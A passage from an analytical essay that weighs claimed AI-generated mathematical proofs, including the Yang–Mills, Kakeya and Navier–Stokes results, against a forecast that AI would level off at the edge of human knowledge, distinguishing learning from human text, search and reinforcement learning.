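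The 26 October announcement that included the Exponential Time Hypothesis also claimed proofs of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders have little reason to rely on it for now.

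A single correct proof of something nobody had proved is enough to show that a machine can go beyond human knowledge. The ten proofs with complete Lean versions are very good evidence that this has happened, even if many of the 700 manuscripts fail and even if OpenAI tried thousands of problems to get them. The failures matter for estimating how often a model solves the open problems it is given.

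One dispute bears directly on Bryson's forecast. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work for the Navier–Stokes proof, which the company denies. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated before the announcement. If the suggestion were true, part of that proof would be mining after all, but this wouldn't explain the hundreds of other results.

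### Mining, search and practice

Bryson forecast a plateau only for mining, so whether these proofs refute her depends on how the models found them. A system can also *search*, by trying many candidates and keeping those that pass a check. It can also practise by *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Both methods can go beyond human knowledge, provided that there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

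DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was already a clear example when Bryson made her forecast. In 2017 it learned to play go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Because it didn't learn from human games, there was no reason for its progress to slow at the human level.

Bryson still emphasises mining. In her 2026 slides, she describes generative AI as retrieving the most likely continuation from a model derived from human culture, and mentions reinforcement learning as a way to train the guardrails that suppress bad answers. This omits another major use of reinforcement learning, which is training models to solve problems, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

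Modern systems combine these methods. A model first learns from human writing, then practises on problems that can be scored, and then searches through many approaches to a new problem. The mathematical results refute the claim that AI as a whole would level off near the boundary of what people know. But a finished proof doesn't show how much each method contributed, so the results can't rule out that mining *by itself* levels off there, which may well be true. Measuring each contribution would require comparing models that differ in only one method.

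They also come from mathematics, a field that suits machines unusually well. Bryson's conditions for a successful shared search were that the searchers can divide up the work, recognise a solution and communicate it. Mathematicians' open problems come as separate questions, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct in minutes at almost no cost. A company may have to wait five years to learn whether a new strategy is right, and it will never find out what would have happened otherwise. Machines get much less feedback from practice and search in such cases, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that they will soon be as far ahead in everything else.

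Communication is the condition that currently causes problems, even in mathematics. Bryson predicted that people and machines would share a boundary of knowledge, which requires people to understand what the machines have found. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that her colleague couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. If the manuscript has a Lean version, he can be fairly sure the theorem is true, but he still doesn't know why and can't yet use the idea behind it to prove anything else.
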